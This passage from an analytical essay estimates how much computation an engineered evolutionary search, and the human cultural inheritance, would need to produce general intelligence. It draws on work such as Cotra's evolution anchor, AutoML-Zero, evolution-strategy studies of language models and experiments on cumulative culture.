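She tested this idea using the mouse genome, which is about as long as ours. She considered a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain that had to learn new video games as well as a person does, with an hour of play per trial. Training it would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020 if it took one trial for each byte of the mouse genome, and about $200 million if the number of trials depended on the size of the network. At the lower price, she thought, somebody should already have built a model that could learn complicated games within minutes, but nobody had, despite various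 attempts. Her evidence dates from July 2020, so it doesn't cover later systems.

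## How much less could an engineered evolutionary search cost?

An engineer who evolved intelligence on a computer could choose the test, the size of the population and the way designs vary. Nobody chose any of these in nature, so there should be room for savings. Shulman and Bostrom had no basis for choosing among their suggested savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. A single V100 chip could perform 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes, which is plainly too little. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where it would reduce 4 × 10^51 FLOP to 4 × 10^26.

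### Where natural selection wastes effort

Much of what decides how many offspring an animal leaves has little to do with intelligence. Intelligence can even be a disadvantage because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it often takes more energy or a longer childhood. In very dangerous surroundings, most animals die before they benefit much from their ability to learn. An engineer could supply the extra energy and keep every candidate running until the end of its test.

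Survival also depends heavily on luck. Suppose one design survives 50% of the time and a slightly better one 51%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 animals of each design. An engineer could give both designs the same problems and score every answer, which should need far fewer runs.

These two savings overlap. In the standard theory of breeding, a trait's average changes each generation in proportion to the correlation between that trait and the number of offspring. Selection for other traits and luck both lower that correlation. If it was typically 0.01 for intelligence, and selecting by a direct test raised it to nearly 1, the engineer would need about a hundredth as many generations. Nobody knows what the correlation was over evolutionary history.

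Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far too large for an efficient search, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support. If her 10^21 nematodes were one species with a mutation rate of 10^-8 per letter of DNA, any given letter would mutate about 10^13 times in every generation, including letters where a change is always fatal. A population of 10^8 would be enough for each letter to mutate about once per generation.

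But some of the extra worms would carry new combinations of mutations. Two particular mutations would occur together in about 10^5 of the 10^21 worms each generation, but only about once every 10^8 generations in the population of 10^8. A smaller population therefore saves the most computation when each mutation is useful by itself, and much less when several have to appear together.

Natural selection also makes no use of similarities between mutations. Even if a hundred changes to one part of a gene have been fatal, another change there is just as likely to occur. An engineer could keep a record and avoid that part. Finally, evolution can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could notice this and explore more widely, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence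 tests.

### How learning can guide selection

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, uses a simulation to show how a search can get past an all-or-nothing problem. Each simulated organism has 20 connections, each turned on or off by its own gene. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible arrangements is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor organisms that are closer to the right arrangement.

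Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave connections open. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. Each organism had 1,000 attempts during its life to set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the correct arrangement. Its expected number of offspring was proportional to

1 + 19*n*/1,000,

where *n* is the number of attempts it had left. What it learned did not change its genes.

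An organism with one wrong gene can never succeed. If it has no wrong genes, replacing an open gene with a right one halves the number of arrangements it has to try. With ten open genes and ten right ones, the average score is about 8. With eight open genes it is about 15, and with five it is about 19, close to the maximum of 20. This lets selection favour genomes that are only partly right. In the simulation of 1,000 organisms, wrong genes nearly disappeared within a few dozen generations. Many genes stayed open, because organisms with only a few open genes learned so quickly that fixing the rest brought little benefit.

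Learning reduced the number of organisms needed for the first success, but not the number of attempts. Given the starting mix of genes, about one organism in 1,800 finds the answer. At roughly 1,000 attempts each, that comes to about 1.8 million attempts. Guessing whole arrangements at random takes about a million attempts, each by a new organism. Needing fewer organisms matters a great deal if growing a new one takes far more computation than one more attempt by an existing one.

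Natural evolution already benefited from animals' ability to learn, and the 10^41 FLOP includes the brain activity involved. An engineer would save computation only by using a better learning method than animals have, or a better way of choosing which designs to test.

### One score or a direction for every parameter

Most AI systems learn by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then changes all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The calculation, called *backpropagation*, works backwards through the network and takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. A full training step includes both, so it takes about as much computation as three trials that only produce a score.

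An *evolution strategy* uses scores alone. It makes *N* copies of a model, adds random changes to the parameters of each copy, and scores them all. It then updates the original parameters, θ, as follows:

new θ = θ + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *R*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ,

where *ε*ᵢ is the set of random changes in copy *i*, *R*ᵢ is its score relative to the average, and α sets the size of the step. Changes that went with good scores are added, and those that went with bad scores are subtracted.

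But each copy yields only one number, which is not enough to identify which of the copy's many changes helped. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) shows that, for a layer of *m* × *n* parameters, the variance of a gradient estimate from one random set of changes is proportional to *mn* + 1. Averaging over *N* sets divides the variance by *N*, so a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 needs about a million sets before the noise is no larger than the gradient.

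In an idealised case where all *d* parameters matter equally, testing *N* sets of changes achieves about *N*/(*N* + *d*) as much progress as one gradient step. With a million parameters, testing a thousand sets achieves about 0.1% as much. A gradient step takes only as much computation as testing three sets, so for the same computation gradient descent makes roughly *d*/3 times as much progress, which is more than 300,000 times as much here.

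The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so applying the same factor to evolution would save about nine orders of magnitude, reducing 10^41 FLOP to 10^32. This is a rough upper limit on what a gradient might save, not an estimate of what engineers can expect. Saving that much would require a gradient for the effect of each letter on intelligence, and none is available, because letters of DNA cannot change by small amounts and their effects pass through years of growth and learning. A gradient may also save less because sexual reproduction already lets selection act on many letters at once, though how well this works is disputed.

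Gradients have less of an advantage in several situations. Some systems contain all-or-nothing steps, so a small change in a parameter has either no effect or a sudden one. In networks that process long sequences, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as they pass back through the network. A gradient also shows only the best direction for a small step, so following it can lead to a local optimum.

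Often the feedback contains little information. If a language model writes a long answer and is scored only on whether the result was right, nobody can directly calculate how each word affected the score. The usual method in such cases is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This still uses backpropagation, but it estimates the gradient from random trials, so the estimate can be very noisy.

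### Evolving a learning method from nothing

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evolution could find a complete learning algorithm starting from empty programs. Each program had separate parts for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from examples. Mutations added, removed or altered instructions, which used 65 mostly simple mathematical operations. In each cycle, the computer picked ten programs at random, copied the best of them with a mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

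Real and colleagues tested random search on their easiest problem, fitting a straight-line relationship. Only one program in 10^7 was acceptable, even after they restricted the operations and program length to those of known solutions. Evolution was five times as efficient on this problem. On other simple problems, as few as one program in 10^12 was acceptable, and evolution did far better than random search because it could build on partial successes.

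In one experiment, the programs had to learn from data produced by small neural networks. Testing them on a single task led to a program with the correct answer for that task built in, while testing them on 100 tasks with different answers led to a program that learned by backpropagation. Random variation had thus produced a program that used gradients, much as natural selection produced brains that learn by means other than selection.

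The main experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days on a simple image recognition task. At the reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, they would have tested about 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 programs. The best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a human-designed two-layer neural network. Real and colleagues tuned the human design with as much computation as they had spent finding and tuning the evolved one.

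The experiment also measured some of the savings available to an engineer. Skipping programs that behaved identically to ones already tested made the search four times as fast. Rejecting poor programs early made it another five times as fast. Together these save a factor of 20, or just over one order of magnitude, which is useful but far less than the 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom considered possible.

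The search produced an algorithm for simple image recognition that was already behind the best human designs of the time. The programs could not express some important techniques, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. The experiment shows that evolution can find learning methods even where good ones are very rare, but it gives little evidence of how much computation it would take to find general intelligence.

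### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied an evolution strategy to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies per round. Earlier experiments had used thousands of copies for models with at most a few million parameters, and researchers had long assumed that the method would be hopeless for models with billions.

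Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the evolution strategy with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, and allowed each method the same number of puzzle attempts. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by three of the seven models, and the average for all seven.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
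|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of all seven models | 7.7 | 25.6 | 29.1 | 44.1 |

In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth as many attempts to match reinforcement learning. It used the same settings throughout, whereas the researchers tuned the other methods for each model. But the comparison covered only one kind of puzzle, and reinforcement learning's gradients are noisy, so it does not show that evolution strategies can compete with gradient descent where an exact gradient is available.

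It is still surprising that so few trials were enough. A second experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers and used 1,000 rounds of 30 copies. That is 30,000 trials, or about one for every 230,000 parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that good solutions may depend on relatively few directions of change. If so, random changes in the other directions would do little harm, and the number of trials needed would not depend on the total number of parameters.

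This probably works only because gradient descent on human text had taught the models a lot, including how to read the puzzle and do arithmetic, before the evolution strategy began. Adjusting such a model is far easier than building one from nothing.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, also tried the harder task. Their method, EGGROLL, makes large populations practical by simplifying the random changes. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, it can draw two lists of 1,000 random numbers and multiply each number in one list by each in the other to get all million changes. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this increases the variance for a layer of that size by only about 0.4%. With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as a simple evolution strategy did.

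Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a small language model from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. Its best result on new text was 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model trained with backpropagation. The two models had different designs and number formats, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better. Both results are also poor, since good language models achieve about one bit per byte or less.

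The population sizes are more informative. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch required large populations, whereas Qiu and colleagues could tune much larger models with 30 copies. Sarkar and colleagues' largest experiment used over a million copies and 16 pieces of text in each round. Even if each copy read only one piece, a round took over a million runs of the model. A gradient step on the same text would take the equivalent of about 48 runs. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the evolution strategy's update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow. Where backpropagation works, an evolution strategy may therefore use far more computation to estimate a gradient that engineers can calculate directly.

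### AlphaStar and a second of evolution

Cotra gives a more direct argument that engineers can do better than evolution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. All the world's nervous systems, running at 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP/s, would perform that much computation in 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. If training were only as efficient as evolution, she argues, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. She adds that AI systems had also used far less computation than evolution to make substantial progress in recognising objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured.

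AlphaStar's task was much narrower than survival, and this might explain the whole difference. One way to check is to ask how many such tasks evolution's total would cover. The answer is

10^41 / 10^23 = 10^18.

Even if a general system had to learn a million skills separately, each as hard as StarCraft, training would take only 10^29 FLOP. So if general intelligence is just a large collection of skills, the narrowness of StarCraft cannot explain the difference.

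But people can also learn new skills quickly, and AlphaStar could not. It played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, about 100,000 times the few years that professional players typically train. A human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for four years performs about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly as much as AlphaStar used to learn the game, so AlphaStar saved no computation compared with a person.

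It is fairer to compare AlphaStar's training with a person learning StarCraft than with the evolution that made people able to learn so quickly, because the person starts with a brain that evolution has already produced. People also designed AlphaStar's network and supplied recordings of human games for the first stage of its training. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that engineers can produce a particular skill without repeating evolution, but it doesn't show how little computation they would need to produce a general ability to learn.

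### Did evolution search among better designs?

Ahuja and Schmidt report two opposing responses to the evolutionary estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, would give the estimate only 3% of the weight in a forecast, instead of Cotra's 10%, because he thinks evolutionary algorithms are very inefficient. Jennifer Lin doubts that anyone can specify a range of designs that includes brains, and she thinks evolution searched a much larger range than the algorithms of 2020 covered. She adds that signals in brains travel both forwards and backwards, which is important for intelligence according to some theories. The rules by which a brain's activity changes from moment to moment also seem to her more complicated than those of artificial networks.

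Lin therefore suggests that researchers first define a space of designs large enough to include brains, then work out how much computation various methods would need to search it. She proposes exhaustive search as one possible upper bound, but for a genome of 3 billion letters that would mean testing about 10^1,800,000,000 sequences. A useful bound would depend on how often good designs occur and whether partial successes lead to them.

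AutoML-Zero supports part of her argument. In earlier work on automated design, experts limited the search to combinations of components known to work, and random search often did nearly as well as more advanced methods. Real and colleagues note that better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics chips to one within two years. This reduction of at least two orders of magnitude came mostly from human knowledge about where to look. But a restricted space can leave out something important, as AutoML-Zero's left out convolution.

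But an engineer doesn't need to find a brain, because a simpler design might be intelligent enough. Lin's argument is a problem for the engineer only if general intelligence depends on features that existing AI designs cannot reproduce. She identifies differences between brains and the networks of 2020, but doesn't show that general intelligence requires them.

Evolution may also have improved the space it was searching. Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's argument that the way genomes are organised helps evolutionary search. For example, if the same genes control the growth of many parts of a body, one mutation can alter all those parts together and still produce a working animal. Much of this organisation developed before there were any neurons, so the 10^41 FLOP figure leaves out the computation needed to produce it. An engineer would also have to design or evolve a substitute.

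## What do humans inherit through culture, and what did it cost to produce?

People don't have to search for solutions they can copy from others. Children learn language, counting and tool use from other people, and their genomes contain none of the words, numbers or tools. Producing this cultural inheritance took a lot of brain activity, and we can put a rough upper limit on how much. There is more dispute about how much the inheritance reduces what genetic evolution has to produce, because researchers disagree about how much of human intelligence comes from better brains and how much from other people's knowledge.

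### How the ratchet works

Many animals learn from each other, but human culture also improves over time. The psychologist Michael Tomasello called this the *ratchet effect*, after a toothed device that moves in only one direction. Somebody invents a crude tool and others copy it, perhaps without changing it for generations. Then somebody improves it, others copy the improved version, and so on. The result is *cumulative culture*, which many researchers define as culture beyond what one person could invent alone.

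*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) uses a less demanding definition. An individual must change its behaviour, others must learn the change, the change must improve performance, and the cycle must repeat with further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this doesn't qualify because no meerkat improves on the habit. Homing pigeons' routes do qualify. In one experiment, a pigeon flew home 12 times alone and then 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. After five "generations", the pigeons flew shorter routes than birds that had made repeated flights alone or with the same partner.

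A pigeon's route can't get any better once it is straight, but human culture has no such obvious limit, because people combine inventions and find new uses for old ones. Shipbuilders, for instance, hung rudders on iron hinges of a kind first made for cathedral and castle doors. Tennie, Call and Tomasello argue in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* that chimpanzee traditions stay within a "zone of latent solutions", the range of behaviour the species is already capable of.

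*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains why building on earlier work makes a search easier. About half of small random changes to a decent bow will improve it, but large random changes rarely help because most miss the few good designs. A person can start from the best bow in the village, whereas an animal that cannot copy has to start from the same inherited first guess as its parents, and its improvements are lost when it dies.

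Cultural evolution can be fast. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks, because the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a partly submerged board to the stern to imitate European rudders. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline. They then found they could shoot from their kayaks. Over the next 50 years, small improvements turned this accident into the modern kayak keel.

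### Why intelligence was not enough in the Arctic

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that humans have succeeded mainly by learning from others, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. As evidence, they describe what happened to people who lacked local knowledge.

Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and when food ran short, the crews tried to leave on foot. They all died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived and completed the passage.

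Local people can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but could not make them. Its population shrank until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced all three.

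These cases are good evidence that people need inherited knowledge, but much weaker evidence that intelligence matters little, because everyone involved had a human brain, and chimpanzees could not have learned from the Baffin Islanders how to build a kayak.

Copying also doesn't necessarily help a population. Suppose that working out how to hunt in current conditions yields ten units of food but takes effort worth four, so people who learn for themselves gain six. At first, someone who copies them gets all ten without that effort, so copying spreads. But people then copy other copiers, and as conditions change, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until copiers also gain only six on average, which leaves the population no better off than before anyone copied.

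Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can make small improvements to what they copy, which takes less effort than starting again. They can also copy whoever is most successful. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you can copy its thickness, its taper and the way he attaches the sinew, even if only the sinew makes a difference.

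Copying of this kind requires little understanding. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible after extensive leaching and toasting. A cook who shortened the process might notice nothing wrong, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the long term. A cook who trusted their own judgement would therefore do worse than one who followed tradition.

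### Toddlers and apes

Comparing people with other apes gives more direct evidence about what the brain contributes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and included keeping track of a hidden reward and using a stick to reach one. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone was looking at or trying to do.

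| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests, correct answers | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tests, correct answers | about 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

The children were ahead on only one of the two kinds of test, which suggests that humans are not simply more intelligent in general. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which allow children to acquire most other human abilities. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

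The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the apes were at a disadvantage in the social tests because a human ran all the tests. The children also had a parent with them and received spoken instructions. In a reply published with the objection, Herrmann's team pointed out that a parent and instructions should have helped with the physical tests too. They had also measured how comfortable each participant was, and found that the children were shyer with strangers than the apes were.

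The age difference is a bigger problem for the wider conclusion. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, with years of brain development still ahead of them. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that later advantage comes from culture and how much from having a brain that is three times as large and continues to mature.

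### Improvement without understanding

In another experiment, 70 French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, and the maximum possible was about 154.

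Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains scored 4.6 out of ten on average and the last ones 4.5, so the wheels had improved without the students understanding them any better.

Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is at the start. Most theories covered one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they had tried a narrower range of designs.

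The experiment shows that a design can improve without anyone learning why, at least on a problem with only two important variables. The students weren't searching blindly, though, because even without a theory they mostly tried sensible positions for the weights. The experiment also doesn't show that a chain of five people does better than one person with 25 attempts, because no one had 25 attempts alone.

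Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied the inheritance of methods rather than objects in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). They recruited 3,450 people online and divided them into 20 populations, each with 12 generations. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. Each comparison swapped the pair if it was in the wrong order, and participants earned more for using fewer comparisons (researchers quoted in MindBlog, 2022).

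Putting six images in order is a standard sorting problem from computer science. They have 720 possible orders. Nine comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish only 512 orders, so no method can guarantee the right one in fewer than ten comparisons. Repeatedly comparing neighbours is easy to learn but can take 15 comparisons. The best methods are harder to discover and to explain.

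Participants discovered several known sorting algorithms. They rarely discovered complex ones, but these survived when participants could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, complex algorithms often died out, and populations settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on. One exceptional person can therefore save later learners a long search, but only if those learners can recognise success and follow the method well enough to repeat it.

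Even humans don't automatically improve on what they learn from others. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, asked children aged four to six to build the tallest tower they could from plasticine and sticks. Eighty children worked in chains of ten and saw earlier towers, while 21 others built alone. The chains did not accumulate improvements beyond what individual children could manage. Children of this age already learn well from others, so cumulative culture probably needs more than the social skills that distinguished the toddlers from the apes.

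### Did intelligence or culture come first?

Psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think human success began with individual reasoning. As Boyd and colleagues describe this view, people evolved an ability to reason about cause and effect that lets them invent tools, traps and weapons for whatever environment they live in. Learning from others then lets many people, over generations, benefit from the effort behind each invention. Someone has to invent things before others can copy them, and people who can understand an invention are more likely to improve it.

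Some theoretical work supports the idea that individual ability has to come before culture. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* concludes that social learning doesn't take hold when individuals know too little, because there is nothing reliable to copy, and that individuals who know a great deal hardly need it. It also cites observations that cumulative culture appears only once individual problem-solving passes certain thresholds. If this is right, genes had to supply a good deal of general problem-solving ability before culture could add much.

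If human abilities come mostly from culture, the genetic difference between humans and other apes could be fairly small. It might consist mainly of a stronger tendency to watch, copy and teach, plus enough memory to remember what others know. But Boyd and colleagues do not claim that culture can replace genes, and they note that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and failed.

Human brains and culture may also have evolved together. Once there was valuable knowledge to learn, selection would have favoured brains better at learning it, and those brains could maintain more knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this may explain the rapid growth of human brains over the last 500,000 years. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace the change to the hunter-gatherer way of life, in which people moved between camps, divided up tasks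 and cooperated with non-relatives. They think teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this kind of society. If so, there may be no clear answer to how much of human intelligence is genetic, because the genes evolved to work in the presence of culture. A human raised without a society might be much less capable than we would expect from their brain size.

None of these views changes the estimate of evolution's computation much. Suppose culture explains the entire difference between humans and chimpanzees, so that an engineer could leave out everything since the two lines split 6 million years ago. Cotra's calculation uses 320 million years for the period since the first neurons. At a constant rate of brain activity, leaving out the last 6 million would cut the total by only about 2%, from 10^41 FLOP to 9.8 × 10^40.

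The dispute matters more for judging how much human evolution depended on luck. If apes needed only a small genetic change to start accumulating culture, the last stage of human evolution is less likely to have depended on an improbable change in brain design. An engineer who had a learner as capable as an ape might then be close to building one that could use human knowledge.

### A billion updates in a generation

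Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture made such a difference because brains learn far faster than genomes change, and culture passes some of what people learn on to later generations.

His calculation runs as follows.

1. A brain makes at least two updates a second, meaning small changes in response to experience.
2. Over a 20-year generation, this comes to more than 1.2 billion updates, while selection changes the genome once.
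3. Suppose only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture permanently. That still leaves more than 100,000 updates per generation.
4. If each one is worth at least as much as one round of selection, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

Pope uses this to argue against expecting AI to repeat the sudden acceleration of human history. He thinks the acceleration came from removing one enormous inefficiency, the loss of nearly all learning at death, and that AI training has no comparably large inefficiency.

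Culture is almost certainly faster than genetic evolution. Greenland's hunters developed a new keel in about two and a half generations. Selection at Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation would have added less than one bit to the genome in that time. The figure of 100,000 is much less certain, because nobody has measured what share of learning survives, and "updates" to a brain and to a genome are different things. If each surviving brain update stores one bit, culture gains about 126,000 bits per generation, which is over 400,000 times Kimura's rate but only about 200 times the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues used as an example. This count also covers only one brain, and a society whose members know different things could add more.

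One critic disputes the biological account behind the numbers. Many animals already pass on information without genes, for example by teaching their young or leaving them a dam to live in. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Monkeys therefore seem to have plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals didn't evolve to do so much sooner.

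A possible answer is that these channels give each generation only a fixed head start, while the head start from human culture keeps growing. Young beavers inherit a dam, but their method of building dams doesn't improve every century. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why only humans developed a head start that grows.

The critic proposes instead that culture became a new evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains at once. It might have begun with a single discovery, such as symbolic language, rather than an increase in how much brains could pass on. To illustrate, he imagines a world where reciting exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes our ancestors 50% fitter. They could have had more than enough capacity to pass on the spell for millions of years before anyone discovered it.

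Studying modern humans can't show whether children's talent for learning from adults started culture or resulted from it, because human genes have been adapting to culture for something like ten thousand generations. Similarly, Chihuahuas are friendlier than wolves, but that doesn't show that people first kept dogs because of an unusually friendly ancestor. The critic therefore warns against drawing firm conclusions about AI from how culture began, which nobody understands. The warning also applies to any claim about how little genes had to contribute.

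### The price of the inheritance

The computation behind culture is easier to limit than its origins are to explain. Assume that about 10^11 people have ever been born, a round number that depends on guesses about births in prehistory. The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP covers 32 years. Many people have lived longer than that, but a large share of all those ever born died as children, so it is a reasonable average. Then:

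10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP.

Another calculation gives a similar answer without counting births. Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for the population before agriculture is 10^7. If the population had stayed at that level for 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, those people's brains would have performed about 10^35 FLOP. Populations since the start of agriculture have been much larger, but over a much shorter time, so including them should not change the order of magnitude.

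| Brain activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One person, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
| All humans who have ever lived | 10^35 |
| Our ancestors over the last 10 million years | 3 × 10^36 |
| Our ancestors since the first neurons | 10^38 |
| All animals since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |

The two rows for ancestors use the earlier rough guess of 10^22 FLOP/s for all their brains together. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems perform 10^35 FLOP in about 320 years.

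10^35 FLOP is far too high an estimate of the computation people used to search for new cultural knowledge. It includes the brain activity they used to walk, chew and recognise faces, and to learn what the previous generation already knew. It also includes the work behind discoveries that were lost or that several people made independently. If, for illustration, 1% of all brain activity went into trying something new, the search took 10^33 FLOP.

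Pope's one ten-thousandth covers only the knowledge that survives, but a search also uses computation on ideas that fail. Multiplying the 10^35 by that fraction instead, which would give 10^31, would wrongly leave out those failures. Reimer's first idea for steadying his kayak was to trail a line behind it. This didn't work, and no modern kayak has one, but trying it was part of the search that led to the keel.

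The ceiling has two weaknesses. First, it depends on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, and his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the ceiling between 10^33 and 10^37 FLOP. Second, it leaves out culture older than our species. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* begins 3.3 million years ago. A population of ten million with brains like ours would have performed about 10^36 FLOP over that time. Earlier members of the human line had smaller brains, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still exceed 10^35 FLOP.

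The estimate also excludes the computation that gave all 10^11 people a brain able to learn a language and copy a skilled neighbour. That computation is part of the 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP of biological evolution. Producing both the brain and the culture would require the sum of the two totals, but adding 10^35 FLOP to 10^41 increases it by only a millionth.

People also tested their ideas against the real world, as when a hunter misjudged the sea ice and fell through. Rerunning this process on a computer would require a substitute for the real world, as would rerunning the evolution of brains. The 10^35 FLOP figure does not include the computation for that substitute.

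## How much search does training on human text avoid?

An AI system that learns from a written procedure can skip the search that led to it, just as a person can. How much computation this saves depends mainly on how hard the procedure was to find, which can vary widely.

### A procedure with 20 steps

Suppose a procedure has 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one combination works. If the only test is whether the finished product works, a blind search may take up to 10^20 trials, or more than 3,000 years at a billion trials a second. Once somebody has found the answer, writing it down takes only about 66 bits, because each choice among ten options takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. That is just over eight letters in an ordinary text file.

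The saving falls quickly if the searcher can test unfinished work, as in Moravec's search by stages.

| A test is available after every | Most trials needed |
|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10^20 |
| 10 steps | 20 billion |
| 5 steps | 400,000 |
| 2 steps | 1,000 |
| 1 step | 200 |

With a test after every step, the written copy saves at most 200 trials, and a patient person could manage without it. Copies help most when feedback comes late or not at all, as with the cyanide in bitter manioc. The saving also depends on how many answers work. If a million of the combinations worked, a blind search would take about 10^14 trials on average. So we can't work out how much search a body of text saves just by counting its bits.

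### Learning the steps by prediction

In *pretraining*, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its error on each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives each of ten options a probability of 10%, its error is 3.32 bits. If it gives the right option a probability of 80%, its error is 0.32 bits. Gradient descent reduces this error.

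A model trained on a written copy of the 20-step procedure therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the procedure itself can be tested only at the end. The feedback also shows which option was right, whereas a failed trial only rules one out. Nobody has to carry out the procedure to train a model on it.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that predicting text both stores knowledge in a model and builds general methods, such as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which other training can work. Patel objected that evolution gave people the ability to find knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He suspects that models rely too much on what they remember, and would like to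 remove some of that knowledge while keeping the general methods.

Patel also calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per token. Its total capacity is still about 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times that of the human genome. Since the model can't store all the text word for word, it has to learn patterns that many texts share. This lets it attempt procedures that nobody has written down, but also makes it likely to get details wrong.

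### From rare successes to reliable ones
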